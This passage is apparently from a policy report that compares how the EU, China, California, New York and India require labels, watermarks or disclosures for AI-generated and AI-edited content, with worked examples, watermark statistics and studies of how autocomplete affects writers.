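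Platforms have added stricter rules for short videos. Zhang reports that since 14 June 2026 uploaders have had to choose from six compulsory tags, including "contains AI-generated content". Platforms refuse to distribute a video without a compliant tag. The AI notice must appear within the first three seconds, and people who deliberately hide their use of AI risk removal, reduced reach or a ban. The word "contains" sets no minimum amount, so a filmed interview with one generated background shot would need the tag, as would a wholly synthetic film. It is less clear whether the tag applies when a creator has used AI only to remove hiss or tighten a script.

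Regulators ran three large operations in 2026. The newspaper Legal Daily (法治日报) reported the figures for the first phase of the campaign against AI misuse in *整治AI应用乱象 专项行动已处置账号2.6万余个* (2026). The business outlet Yicai (第一财经) reported those on video tags in *短视频内容标注不规范 一批账号和平台被处置* (2026). Xinhua reported the second phase.

| Operation | Reported | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI misuse, first phase, from April | 6 July 2026 | Over 14,000 AI products, 6 million items and 26,000 accounts |
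| Short-video tagging, from May | 10 July 2026 | Over 241,000 videos removed, 21,000 accounts penalised, 1.275 million tags corrected or added |
| AI misuse, second phase | 2 September 2026 | Over 5.61 million items, 49,000 accounts, and 2,400 sites and apps |

The first phase targeted poor labelling, along with unregistered models, weak safety filters and the poisoning of AI systems' data. The totals don't show how many cases involved labels. The tagging figures are also hard to interpret because they cover all six tags. The cases that the CAC published with these figures were staged scenes, such as a single father delivering meals with his child, and none of the descriptions mentions AI.

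According to a related headline beside *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (香港中通社, Hong Kong China News Agency, 2026), regulators penalised 13,421 accounts over false information that carried no AI label, so falsehood was part of the offence there too.

The second phase shows the same priorities. The state news site 中国网 reproduces the CAC's seven groups of typical cases in *中央网信办深入开展"清朗·整治AI应用乱象"专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), including invented disaster footage, face-swapped celebrities, violent cartoons for children and vulgar rewrites of classic novels. The group closest to writing concerns accounts that promoted software for automatically running social media profiles that pose as real people and publish masses of near-identical posts. None of the published cases involved someone who had only used AI to polish their own post. That is some reassurance for ordinary writers, though the regulator may choose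 different examples in its next campaign.

### What the rule leaves out of account

Chinese regulators ask whether AI generated or synthesised the content and, for the visible label, whether the service is a kind that could mislead people. They do not ask how many of the words a person wrote, whose ideas the content expresses, or whether an editor checked it, although Chinese courts do examine human contribution in copyright cases. A newspaper that verified every line of an AI-written article would have the same duty to declare it on a Chinese platform as an account that posted it without reading it.

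Under China's rule, providers don't have to sort outputs one by one, as they do under the EU rule. A Chinese chatbot company can put one permanent label on the screen and the same metadata in every file. The burden shifts to the people who publish the content. The Polish doctor who asks a chatbot to make her leaflet read naturally would have an arguable case for exemption in the EU if the changes were minor. If she posted the leaflet on Xiaohongshu, she would have no exemption to claim and would have to rely on the platform and the CAC prioritising more serious cases.

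## Deep fakes and US disclosure laws: whether people would be misled

The EU's rule on deep fakes depends on what viewers and listeners would believe. Under Article 3(60) of the AI Act, an image, recording or video that AI has made or altered is a deep fake if it resembles existing people, things, places or events and someone would wrongly take it to be "authentic or truthful". The definition sets no minimum amount of AI work, so a small AI edit to a picture may require a label even though some pictures made entirely by AI may not.

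The definition doesn't cover text, so for the health column the rule matters only for the photo and any audio version. An editor's review can exempt text from labeling, but it doesn't exempt a deep fake.

### Four criteria

The European Commission splits the definition of a deep fake into four criteria, and content must meet all of them. The first is resemblance, which must be "appreciable". The deployer considers how far the content's distinctive features match those of its subject, though the two need not be identical.

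The subject must also be "existing", which the Commission reads loosely to cover any person or thing that could plausibly exist or have existed. An invented but realistic woman therefore qualifies, but a dragon or an elephant driving a car does not. "Existing persons" more naturally means real people, and a court could read it that way. The looser reading fits the purpose of the rule better, since an invented eyewitness to a flood can deceive people as easily as a copy of a real one.

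Third, the content must show persons, objects, places, entities or events. "Entities" means animals and other living things, and "objects" includes buildings, artworks and consumer goods, so this criterion excludes very little.

The fourth criterion, false appearance, decides most cases. Because the Act says "authentic or truthful", content can meet this criterion by giving a false impression either of its authenticity (how it came about, such as whether the person really spoke) or of its truthfulness (whether what it shows is correct). One of the Commission's examples is a video in which a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulates employees on the year's results. The video would be a deep fake even if the results were accurate and the executive had approved every word.

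Whether content is a deep fake depends partly on what the audience expects, and the deployer's intentions don't matter. A photorealistic look makes a deep fake more likely but doesn't settle the question. Cinema audiences know that film-makers invent scenery, so real actors in front of an AI-generated prairie are not a deep fake, but footage that uses AI to make an actor look thirty years younger probably is one. Deep fakes that are evidently artistic or satirical still need a disclosure, but in a form that doesn't spoil the work. If a work is both creative and informative, the ordinary labelling rule applies.

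Under the Commission's approach, deployers must consider everyone who is reasonably likely to see the content when judging whether it would mislead people. If children or elderly people are among them and would be taken in, that may be enough for the content to count as misleading. The Commission uses a different test for chatbots, which is whether an average person could tell that they are talking to one.

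### Small edits that count and large ones that don't

An advertisement that shows a real car against an AI-generated landscape is usually outside the definition, provided it doesn't mislead anyone about the car. The definition does cover an AI-generated image that makes a product look better than it is. Suppose a burger chain photographs its burger and uses AI to put it on a beach at sunset. The advertisement probably doesn't need a label, even though AI has replaced nearly the whole picture. If the chain also uses AI to make the meat look a few millimetres thicker, the advertisement needs a label.

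Edits between those two are harder to classify. The Commission lists colour correction and "cosmetic adjustments and enhancements" among changes that may be too minor to matter, yet one of its examples of a deep fake is an image that makes a product "more appealing" than in real life. Making the lettuce greener fits both descriptions. Whether it counts as a deep fake depends on whether customers would be misled about the actual burger, so advertisers have no fixed limit to follow.

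The Commission also lists removing a passer-by as a potentially minor edit. However, it warns that substantial AI editing of backgrounds in journalistic images, beyond standard technical and editorial practice, may affect how people perceive the images. Removing a passer-by would matter in a photo for a report on a curfew, but not in an advertisement for park benches.

The newspaper knows the headline and caption but the photo tool's provider doesn't, so the two can reach different decisions. The provider might treat the passer-by as background and leave the file unmarked, while the newspaper might still have to label the photo for readers because of the story beside it. The reference to standard practice also gives weight to the customs of each trade. An edit that is routine at a lifestyle magazine may go well beyond what a news desk allows.

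### State laws and federal attempts to override them

The United States has no general federal law that requires labels on AI content. *New York Synthetic Performer Law*, a June 2026 guide from the law firm Manatt, describes states as stepping in because there is no comprehensive federal framework.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. The order does not itself displace any state law, according to JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department was due to flag "onerous" state laws to the task force, but that the order named only Colorado's. That law concerns discrimination by algorithms, not the labeling of AI content. The Justice Department joined a lawsuit against it in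 April 2026.

Congress could override some state AI laws. In June, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the affected laws as those related to AI development. That wording seems more likely to cover a rule for companies that build AI systems, such as California's, than a rule for advertisers, such as New York's. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The state rules apply unless Congress passes such a bill or a court strikes a state law down.

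### California: "created or altered"

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), or SB 942, requires AI companies to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio from their systems. The disclosure gives the company's name, the system and its version, the time, and a unique identifier. Companies must also offer a free tool that reads the disclosure. The legislature has amended the Act twice, through AB 853 in October 2025 and SB 1000 in September 2026. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains the 2026 changes.

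| Date | What applies | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Hidden disclosures, optional visible labels and a free detection tool, from providers with over a million monthly users | SB 942, AB 853 |
| 30 September 2026 | Revised duties for providers of any size; no duty to offer a visible label | SB 1000 |
| 1 January 2027 | Large platforms must detect provenance data and show it to users | AB 853 |
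| 1 January 2028 | New cameras, phones and recorders must embed hidden disclosures by default | AB 853 |
| 1 January 2029 | End of an exemption for systems that mainly serve as assistive technology | SB 1000 |

Under the Act, the hidden disclosure requirement depends on whether the system "created or altered" the content, not on whether anyone would be misled. An AI-generated dragon needs the disclosure as much as an AI-generated politician does, because the duty falls on the toolmaker, who can't know what the audience will think.

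The original Act left it unclear whether altered content, such as an edited photograph, needed a hidden disclosure. The optional visible label and the detection tool covered content that the system had "created or altered". The clause on hidden disclosures covered only content it had "created", yet required the disclosure to name the system that "created or altered" the content. Under SB 1000, altered content now needs a hidden disclosure unless the change is only a "minor modification" such as cropping, resizing or a change to colour. The disclosure must also record whether the system created or altered the content. China's metadata label doesn't include this distinction.

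Unlike the EU's editing exemption, California's exclusion for colour changes has no condition about meaning, according to Morrison Foerster's summary. If an AI tool darkened a candidate's skin in a photograph, the tool's maker would have to mark the result in the EU but might call it a minor modification in California. Removing the passer-by is the reverse case. The tool has to invent whatever was behind him, which is hardly like cropping or resizing, so the file probably needs a disclosure in California whatever story it illustrates.

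Platforms have a different threshold. From January 2027, AB 853 requires platforms with more than two million monthly users to tell users when provenance data reliably indicates that AI "generated or substantially altered" an item. The Act doesn't define "substantially", so a photograph with a modest AI edit could contain a disclosure that the platform doesn't have to show.

Text is a bigger gap. The Act's definition of a generative AI system includes systems that produce text, but its duties cover only images, video and audio. The Act includes no reason for this. One likely explanation is that the disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, and text loses its metadata when someone copies and pastes it. The EU requires marks on text anyway. When the California law took effect, the chairs of the European working group on marking described their rules as "aligned" with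 it, according to the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026; the statutory date is August 2). The rules still differ on text, so the health column's summary would need a mark in the EU but not in California.

A company that breaks the Act faces a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately.

### California's election law and the First Amendment

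California used a test much closer to the EU's in AB 2839, a 2024 law on election media. It defined "materially deceptive" content as audio or visual media that someone had intentionally created or modified digitally so that it would "falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". Among other things, the law banned such content if it showed a candidate doing or saying something they had not done or said and was reasonably likely to harm their reputation or electoral prospects. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024), the ban on advertisements applied within 120 days of an election.

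This wording didn't cover ordinary editing, since brightening a picture of a candidate doesn't make her appear to do something she never did. It could cover splicing together halves of two different sentences, with or without AI. The "reasonable person" is also less easily fooled than the most vulnerable viewers whom EU deployers must keep in mind.

On 29 August 2025, in *Kohls v. Bonta*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down California's law on election deep fakes for violating the First Amendment. Christopher Kohls and the other plaintiffs make political parody. Judge John Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deep fakes, but found that the state had not chosen the least restrictive means. He also found the law unconstitutionally vague.

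Part of the problem was specific to AB 2839. It banned fakes that could harm a candidate but not those that could help one. It also required parodists to add a disclaimer in a prescribed format, which the court had already found in 2024 was probably unlawful compelled speech. A better-drafted law could avoid the first defect and reduce the second by setting lighter disclosure rules for satire, as the EU does.

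Another objection applies more broadly. The judge treated the law as a restriction on content partly because it sorted speech by whether it was true, which any test of whether people would be misled has to do. A trial court's ruling doesn't bind courts in other states, but election laws with similar wording are open to the same argument. Labels for commercial advertising are easier to defend because American courts protect advertising less strongly than political speech.

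Earlier that month the same judge had struck down AB 2655, which would have required social media platforms to remove election deep fakes that users reported, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). He held that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts. California has appealed, and the two sides filed their main briefs in January and March 2026, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

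When the court first blocked AB 2839, a separate California rule remained in place. It requires candidates and political committees to disclose when they use AI to create or substantially alter an advertisement.

### New York: people who don't exist

The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S8420A* (2025), in force since 9 June 2026, requires advertisers to disclose conspicuously that an advertisement contains a "synthetic performer". The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The bill as first introduced, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), defines a synthetic performer as a digital asset created, reproduced or modified with generative AI or a software algorithm, and intended to give the impression of a human performance by someone "not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer".

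This test is narrower than asking whether the advertisement misleads. Croke Fairchild's *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) notes that the presence of a synthetic performer triggers the duty to disclose, even if the advertisement is not otherwise false or misleading. An advertiser must disclose an AI-generated shopper on an accurately photographed sofa, but this law doesn't require disclosure of AI used to make the sofa look plumper. The duty also depends on actual knowledge, so it doesn't apply to an advertiser who doesn't know that a stock image shows an invented person.

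The definition in New York's AI disclosure law depends on whether the person shown is recognisable. Loeb & Loeb's *NY Enacts First of Its Kind AI Disclosure Law* summarises the law as covering AI that creates or "significantly" alters human likenesses, but the definition doesn't include that word. Smoothing a real model's skin requires no notice because she is still identifiable, but using AI to give her an invented face does, because the person on screen is no longer recognisable as anyone. A convincing copy of a film star is outside the law because the star is recognisable, though she keeps any rights that other laws give her. The law also exempts audio advertisements and those in which AI only translates a human performer's words.

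According to Law360's *Calif. AI Law Requires Ads To Disclose 'Synthetic Performers'*, Governor Gavin Newsom has since signed a California bill, backed by the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, that requires advertisements shown in the state to disclose AI-generated actors.

### The same edits under three laws

The table shows how the EU's deep-fake rule, California's AI Transparency Act and New York's advertising law apply to work done by an AI tool, in cases that all three could cover.

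| What the AI does | EU: label from the publisher or advertiser | California: hidden disclosure from the toolmaker | New York: notice in the advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops a product photo and corrects its colour | Usually no | No | No |
| Puts a real car on an invented mountain road | Usually no | Yes | No |
| Makes a burger thicker than the real one | Yes | Yes | No |
| Removes a passer-by from a news photo | If it changes what readers would believe | Probably | Not an advertisement |
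| Invents a shopper who praises a product | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shows a film star endorsing a product she has never used | Yes | Yes | No |
| Clones a presenter's voice for a radio advertisement | If listeners would think it was the presenter | Yes | No |

California's rule is the most definite because a company can usually tell from the operation whether it must disclose. It also treats the harmless mountain road and the fake endorsement alike. The EU rule distinguishes them, but someone has to judge what the audience would think of each.

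### Guessing who will see it

The EU test suits the way people now make pictures and recordings because nobody needs a record of which changes a person made and which an AI system made. A newspaper could use an AI tool to remove noise from every photo without having to label any of them. It could still have to label a crowd photo if AI had changed one face to that of a minister who wasn't there.

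The same file can be a deep fake in one setting and not in another. Suppose a satirical magazine sends subscribers a realistic AI image of a minister asleep in parliament. Subscribers expect jokes, so the image may not falsely appear authentic to them, and the magazine may not need to label it. One subscriber then reposts it without the magazine's name, and strangers believe it. The European Commission does not expect deployers to consider sharing by third parties beyond the audience they could reasonably foresee. The subscriber isn't a deployer, having only passed on someone else's image. If the magazine's images go viral every month, it has a weaker case for leaving off the label, because wider sharing is then foreseeable.

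The rule on vulnerable viewers has the opposite effect. Almost anyone may visit a national newspaper's website, including children and people who have never heard of image generators. If the newspaper must consider the most easily deceived among them, nearly every realistic AI image could need a label, even though a journal for radiologists could run the same image without one.

Deployers also judge for themselves whether their audiences would be misled, and they have an interest in concluding that nobody would be. The Commission's explanation of the definition doesn't require evidence of how people react. An authority that disagreed could show the image to a sample of readers, but otherwise it would only be guessing too.

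Under the EU definition, content is not a deep fake if the people likely to see it don't expect it to be authentic. As advertisers use invented shoppers more often, fewer viewers will expect a shopper to be real. An advertiser could eventually argue that its synthetic family needs no label because everyone knows that families in advertisements are synthetic. That argument would take longer to become plausible because less experienced viewers are also considered, but the definition doesn't rule it out. New York's law does, because it requires a notice for an invented performer however few people are fooled.

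## Translation, autocomplete and other short outputs

New York lets an advertiser use AI to translate a performer's words without a notice, but other rule-makers treat translation differently. When AI translates a journalist's column, it keeps her points but replaces all her wording. With autocomplete, she approves each phrase before it enters the column, but the AI system chooses the words and sometimes the idea.

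### EU translations: no mark, but perhaps a label

The European Commission lists "AI-generated translations of text" among the minor alterations that providers do not have to mark, and it attaches no conditions. The exemption is practical because the EU has 24 official languages, and companies and public bodies there use machine translation every day.

The exemption covers all translations, so the provider doesn't have to check whether a particular one is accurate. If the chatbot turns "may improve sleep" into "improves sleep", the translated column makes a stronger medical claim than the original, but the output still needs no mark. It is less clear whether a mark is needed when a user asks for a German version "with more punch". Rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning needs one, but the guidelines don't cover translation and rewriting in a single output.

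The newspaper's duty to label is separate. Under Article 50(4), a publisher need not label AI text on a matter of public interest if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. The Commission says an AI-supported translation of a human-written article can meet this exemption once a person has reviewed the translation. Translations would not need an exemption if they never required a label, so the example implies that a newspaper must label an unreviewed translation of its health column, even though the company that made the translation need not mark it.

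The Act's structure supports that reading, because the editing exemptions appear in Article 50(2), which binds providers, and Article 50(4) has its own list of exemptions. But a publisher could argue that an exempt translation is not manipulated text at all. The guidelines on labelling refer back to the chapter on marking for what it means to generate or manipulate text, and that chapter covers content if AI has manipulated it "beyond standard editing". The stricter reading is better, since the Commission's example would otherwise be pointless, but only a court can settle the question.

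Under the stricter reading, text that AI reformulates after an editor has signed it off counts as AI-generated or manipulated. An editor's approval of a Polish column therefore wouldn't cover a German version that the web desk produces with AI an hour later. An authority would also struggle to find unlabelled translations, because there is no mark to look for.

The same German translation needs no label if a reader generates it in her own browser. The Commission doesn't treat a news summary as published when only the person who requested it can see it, and the same reasoning applies to a translation that only one reader can see.

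The marking exemption also makes it easy for AI-written text to lose its mark. Suppose a chatbot writes and watermarks an article in English, and a user translates it with another company's tool. The watermark is a pattern in the English words, so it disappears, and the second company doesn't have to add one. The European Commission's code of practice requires signatories to make their marks as robust as is technically feasible against common alterations. These include "translation cycles", in which someone translates a text into another language and back, so the requirement helps only if the text is translated back into English.

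### Transcripts, subtitles and cloned voices

The EU and India exempt transcription. The EU's exemption covers transcripts of conversations, so when a journalist uses AI to transcribe a recorded interview, the provider doesn't have to mark the transcript, but it does have to mark a summary of the same interview.

India's rules also exclude translation, provided that the tool does not generate or alter any material part of the underlying recording. The exclusion clearly helps someone who adds subtitles to a video, but it makes no difference to a written column because the rules don't cover text. Dubbing is harder to fit within the exclusion because the tool replaces the speaker's voice, which is a material part of most interviews.

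In the EU, dubbing with a cloned voice needs a mark because it produces realistic speech in a specific person's voice. A broadcaster that dubs an interview into German this way may also have to label it as a deep fake if viewers would think the interviewee really spoke German, even if the translation is accurate. In California, the maker of the dubbing tool would have to add a hidden disclosure.

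### Translated books, copyright and China

Amazon treats an AI translation of a book as AI-generated, and the author must declare it even after heavy editing. The EU doesn't require a label on a novel translated or written by AI. Amazon's approach suits books because someone who buys a translated novel is paying partly for the translator's choice of words, which a test based on meaning would not cover.

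Wording also matters in copyright law. A human translator normally acquires rights in the translation, separate from the author's rights in the original. American copyright protects only human authorship, so nobody is likely to acquire such rights in wording that a machine chose. The original author keeps her rights, so if a rival site copied the machine-translated health column, the journalist could still object. A nineteenth-century novel is out of copyright, so others could probably copy a publisher's AI translation of it freely.

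China's Measures have no explicit exception for translation. *9月起施行！网信办发布AI生成合成内容标识办法* reproduces the Chinese text, in which neither the definition of covered content nor Article 4, on where labels go, mentions translation or length.

As with grammar correction, whether a translation needs a visible label probably depends on the product. A chatbot's translations need one. The provider of a dedicated translation engine could argue that its service neither imitates a person nor significantly alters "information content", since a faithful translation preserves the information. The provider would still have to add the hidden label, which is required no matter how much the service changes. Four days before the Measures took effect, China's cybersecurity standards committee adopted a practice guide on hidden labels in text files, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on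 Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Text Content*.

### Why a watermark needs length

A language model writes one token at a time, usually with several plausible tokens to choose from. In one common watermark, the provider uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to split the vocabulary in half at every step, then nudges the model towards one half. About half the tokens in ordinary text fall in the favoured half by chance. Watermarked text contains somewhat more of these tokens, and a detector with the key can count them.

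If a watermark raises the share of favoured tokens from 50% to 60%, it adds about *n*/10 favoured tokens to a text of *n* tokens. The count in unmarked text varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √*n*/2, so the watermark's effect is √*n*/5 standard deviations. That is 1.0 for 25 tokens and 2.8 for 200.

| Length of text | Favoured tokens expected by chance | Favoured tokens with the watermark | Odds that unmarked text scores as high |
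|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens (one long suggestion) | 12.5 | 15 | 1 in 5 |
| 80 tokens (the column's summary) | 40 | 48 | 1 in 20 |
| 200 tokens | 100 | 120 | 1 in 350 |
| 750 tokens | 375 | 450 | 1 in 40 million |

A detector that used these scores as its cut-off would still miss about half of the watermarked texts, so real detectors need longer texts than the table suggests. Predictable text is also harder to watermark, because when only one word fits naturally, the model can't choose another without writing badly. Autocomplete is especially hard to watermark because it is meant to suggest the most likely continuation.

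For this reason the EU code excuses signatories from watermarking "very short text", which it defines as under 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Its drafters expect the threshold to fall as methods improve. Signatories must watermark longer text, even though watermarks are less reliable there than in very long text. However, they may restrict the detector for unformatted text to verified experts such as fact-checkers, journalists and regulators, so readers might be unable to check the health column.

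### Short outputs under the EU rules

The guidelines separately exclude some short outputs from the marking duty, including single words, image captions, button labels and alt text, the descriptions that screen readers speak aloud. According to Reed Smith, the Commission added this explicit exclusion in the final version. The Commission's general reason for excluding content is that marking it would not help people tell AI content from other content. That is convincing for a button label but less so for a caption, because a caption with the wrong city or date can make a genuine photograph misleading.

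Many outputs, such as the 60-word summary of the health column, are too long for this exclusion and too short for a watermark. The Commission requires marks on AI summaries, but a signatory doesn't have to watermark this one because it is only about 80 tokens long. If the chatbot displays it in a chat window, there is also no file to hold metadata. The translation doesn't need a mark, although at roughly 1,200 tokens it is long enough to watermark.

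A company that hasn't signed the code can't rely on the 200-token threshold in the same way. But the Act requires marking solutions to be reliable only as far as technically feasible, so the company could make the same argument from that wording, though it would have to supply its own evidence.

The newspaper's visible label has no token threshold. The Commission excludes short texts only if they don't materially communicate knowledge, opinions or facts. For example, it says an AI-generated social media message from a weather service warning people about a storm needs a label, unless a person has reviewed it. A twenty-word warning could therefore need a visible label but no watermark.

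### Thirty accepted suggestions

Now suppose the journalist writes the column in a word processor that suggests up to 25 tokens at a time. She accepts thirty suggestions totaling 750 tokens, or roughly 560 of the column's 900 words. If each suggestion counts as a separate output, none is long enough to need a watermark under the code. If she had asked a chatbot for the same 560 words all at once, the provider would have had to watermark them.

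No EU marking rule counts suggestions cumulatively. The guidelines apply the marking duty to outputs, and the code doesn't specify whether a provider should measure each suggestion or the document it goes into. Other regimes differ in what they count.

| Rule | What it applies to | Effect on the thirty suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| EU code, watermark | Text of 200 tokens or more | None, if each suggestion counts separately |
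| EU code, signed metadata | Files that can hold metadata | A Word or PDF export may need it |
| EU label for public-interest text | The published text, with no minimum AI share | Label, unless a person reviewed the column and someone holds editorial responsibility |
| China, user's declaration | The whole post, with no minimum | The writer should probably declare it |
| US copyright registration | The finished work, apart from trivial AI material | Unclear whether thirty small pieces are trivial |
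| California and India | Images, audio and video | None |

Signed metadata is the closest the EU comes to a rule for providers that counts short outputs together. The code requires it for text in formats such as Word, PDF and HTML, and states no exception for short text. A word processor with built-in autocomplete could record the suggestions a columnist accepts and flag the file when she exports it. Whether it must do so is uncertain, because its provider could argue that such short suggestions fall under the guidelines' exclusion for short outputs. Pasting the column into the newspaper's publishing system would remove the flag.

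The label applies to the finished article, so nobody has to add up the accepted AI phrases. One of the Commission's examples is a lifestyle article in which AI manipulated only parts. A newspaper would normally not need to label a column its editor had checked, but a professional blogger who published the same column without review would. The Commission doesn't specify how many accepted phrases make a human text count as manipulated.

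In China, a provider can put the visible notice in the writing window or beside the text, so a permanent notice under the editor would probably cover every suggestion. The journalist would see that notice, but the column's readers would learn about the AI only if she declared it.

Watermarking each suggestion would be more useful than it appears from the 25-token row, because a detector can examine the whole column. If 60% of the tokens in the thirty suggestions were favoured, along with the usual 50% of her own 450 tokens, the column would contain about 675 favoured tokens, compared with 600 expected by chance. Unmarked text of that length would score as high about once in 120,000 columns. In practice the signal would be weaker, since she would edit some suggestions and autocomplete leaves the model few choices, but a provider that tests only single suggestions would still miss evidence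 that accumulates in the finished text.

### What suggestions do to the writing

Counting tokens would capture only the suggested words that a writer accepts, but experiments suggest that autocomplete also affects the words she types herself. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The others received suggestions from a version of GPT-3 instructed to argue for or against social media, and could accept them word by word.

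Five hundred other people then judged the opinion expressed in each sentence of the posts. Participants with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side. In a later survey, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said that social media was good for society, against 35% of the control group. Yet the model wrote only 11.5% of sentences in full, and participants wrote 63% without accepting any suggestions. Convenience explained some of the effect, since people who finished in under 160 seconds leaned further towards the model's view. The effect was smaller but still clear among those who took four to six minutes.

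Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, re-analysed 1,291 of those sessions and interviewed 19 people who had just written with a similar tool. The median assisted writer took 28 words of a 112-word essay from the assistant. The researchers sorted suggestions and essays into twenty topics. How often the AI suggested a topic accounted for 85% of the variation in how much the essays covered it, and 51% of the variation in how much participants covered it in the text they typed themselves.

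Those percentages somewhat overstate the AI's influence, because the writer's own text also affects what an autocomplete model suggests. Topics also differed between the AI and control groups, which is firmer evidence because the researchers assigned people at random. In the interviews, one participant credited the suggestions with bringing up misinformation and hate speech. Another, who had reworded what the tool offered, described the result as "the same ideas, but just written differently." Others wrote counterarguments to suggestions they had rejected, so the AI supplied the subject but none of the words.

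Later experiments tested more topics and newer models. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), a news report, describes a study by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues in which 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing. Some received suggestions of about 24 words in favour of it. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those of people who wrote alone. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions, although people who refuse every suggestion may differ from the control group in other ways.

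In a second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, felons' voting rights, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions again moved towards the AI's side. Telling people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift. A notice in the writing window may therefore do little to protect writers from the tool's influence, even if it is accurate. Both this study and the 2023 one used models that the researchers had deliberately biased, so neither shows how far an ordinary email assistant shifts people's opinions.

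Other kinds of notice may reduce how much people rely on AI suggestions. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) tested an overview of the AI's values, which people saw before they wrote with suggestions of at most ten words. As its title indicates, they relied on the AI less. This doesn't contradict the failed warnings, because people who rely less on suggestions may still change their opinions.

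Evidence from real use comes mainly from tools that write whole drafts. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) uses 1.5 million petitions from Change.org, which in 2023 added a tool that turns a short description into a petition. The United States, Britain and Canada had full access eleven weeks before Australia, so the researchers could compare trends in the two groups. They estimate that AI wrote more than half of the petitions posted by people with access.

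Access lengthened the median petition by about 54 words, or 49%, and raised its reading level by one and a half school grades. It didn't help petitions attract comments or signatures. Petitions also became 23% more similar on a score that compares numerical representations of their texts. Some of that increase may reflect their added length, because *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) argues that such scores respond to length first. The new median length was about 164 words, or 220 tokens. Under the EU code, an AI-written petition of that length would be barely long enough to need a watermark.

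## Human review as a way out of the label

A newspaper in the EU can publish an unlabeled health column written entirely by AI, as long as a competent person checks the text and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. This exemption, in Article 50(4) of the AI Act, applies to published text on matters of public interest, regardless of how much of it AI wrote.

### Which texts need the exemption

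The European Commission treats a text as published when an indeterminate and fairly large number of unrelated people can read it, whether or not they pay. A memo on a company's internal network, a message to a small closed group or a consultant's advice to one client does not count as published.

The text must also be meant to convey knowledge, opinions or facts on something that merits public debate, even if only in one town. The Commission's list of topics includes politics, the courts, consumer safety and cultural developments, so the rule applies well beyond newspapers, for example to an investor report on a listed company's website. It does not cover advertisements and product descriptions unless they make claims about matters such as health or sustainability. A furniture shop could publish an AI-written description of a sofa's colour without a label, but if the description also claimed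 that the fabric resists fire, the shop would need either a label or a proper review.

### What counts as a check

The Commission's guidelines define human review and editorial control separately, and a publisher needs only one of them. Human review is a deliberate examination of the text's substance by one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement of the subject. Under editorial control, someone such as an editor-in-chief must have the power to approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds, and must use it in practice. Both include checking the facts, which the guidelines call a minimum requirement for review.

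Correcting spelling and grammar is not enough to avoid the label. Neither is a written editorial policy by itself, an automated check, or a quick approval by an editor who never engages with the content. One of the Commission's examples of insufficient review is a website where a second AI system reviews and edits AI-written articles before a person quickly checks the grammar.

"Relevant knowledge" is the least certain part of the definition, because the guidelines don't specify how much knowledge is enough for a technical subject. A copy editor who knows nothing about sleep medicine could correct all the punctuation in the health column and still not qualify. The newspaper probably doesn't have to hire a doctor, because deployers may rely on the professional standards of their own trade, and a trained reporter can compare a claim with the study behind it.

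Any "substantive" AI change made after an editor has signed off an article, including a translation, cancels the exemption. Running a spellchecker at that stage is probably safe. Using AI to shorten the article for a phone app is riskier, because a cut can remove the sentence that qualified a medical claim. A newspaper that adapts articles for several formats therefore has to finish its AI work before the editor reads them, or have the editor read each version.

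### Someone to answer for the text

The exemption also requires someone to hold ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including the review. This can be an individual, an editorial board or the publishing company. The Commission wants the identity and contact details of that person, organisation or role to be easy to find. It accepts their placement in a website's terms and conditions, although a label hidden there would not be valid.

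An established newspaper usually prints these details already. The condition is harder to meet for an anonymous website that publishes AI articles about elections, because its owner would have to give up anonymity to avoid the label. The European Media Freedom Act, the EU's law on media independence, uses the term "editorial responsibility" too, but there it means effective control over what a media service publishes, whether or not national law makes anyone liable. In the AI Act, the term also applies outside the media, for example to a research centre that runs a blog.

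The guidelines don't require the reviewer and the author to be different people. A climate scientist who prompted a chatbot to write a book, checked it claim by claim and published it under her own name could plausibly qualify for the exemption. The Commission's example of a book that would not qualify is a self-published, AI-generated book on climate change that no competent person has reviewed.

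### A checked AI article and an unchecked summary

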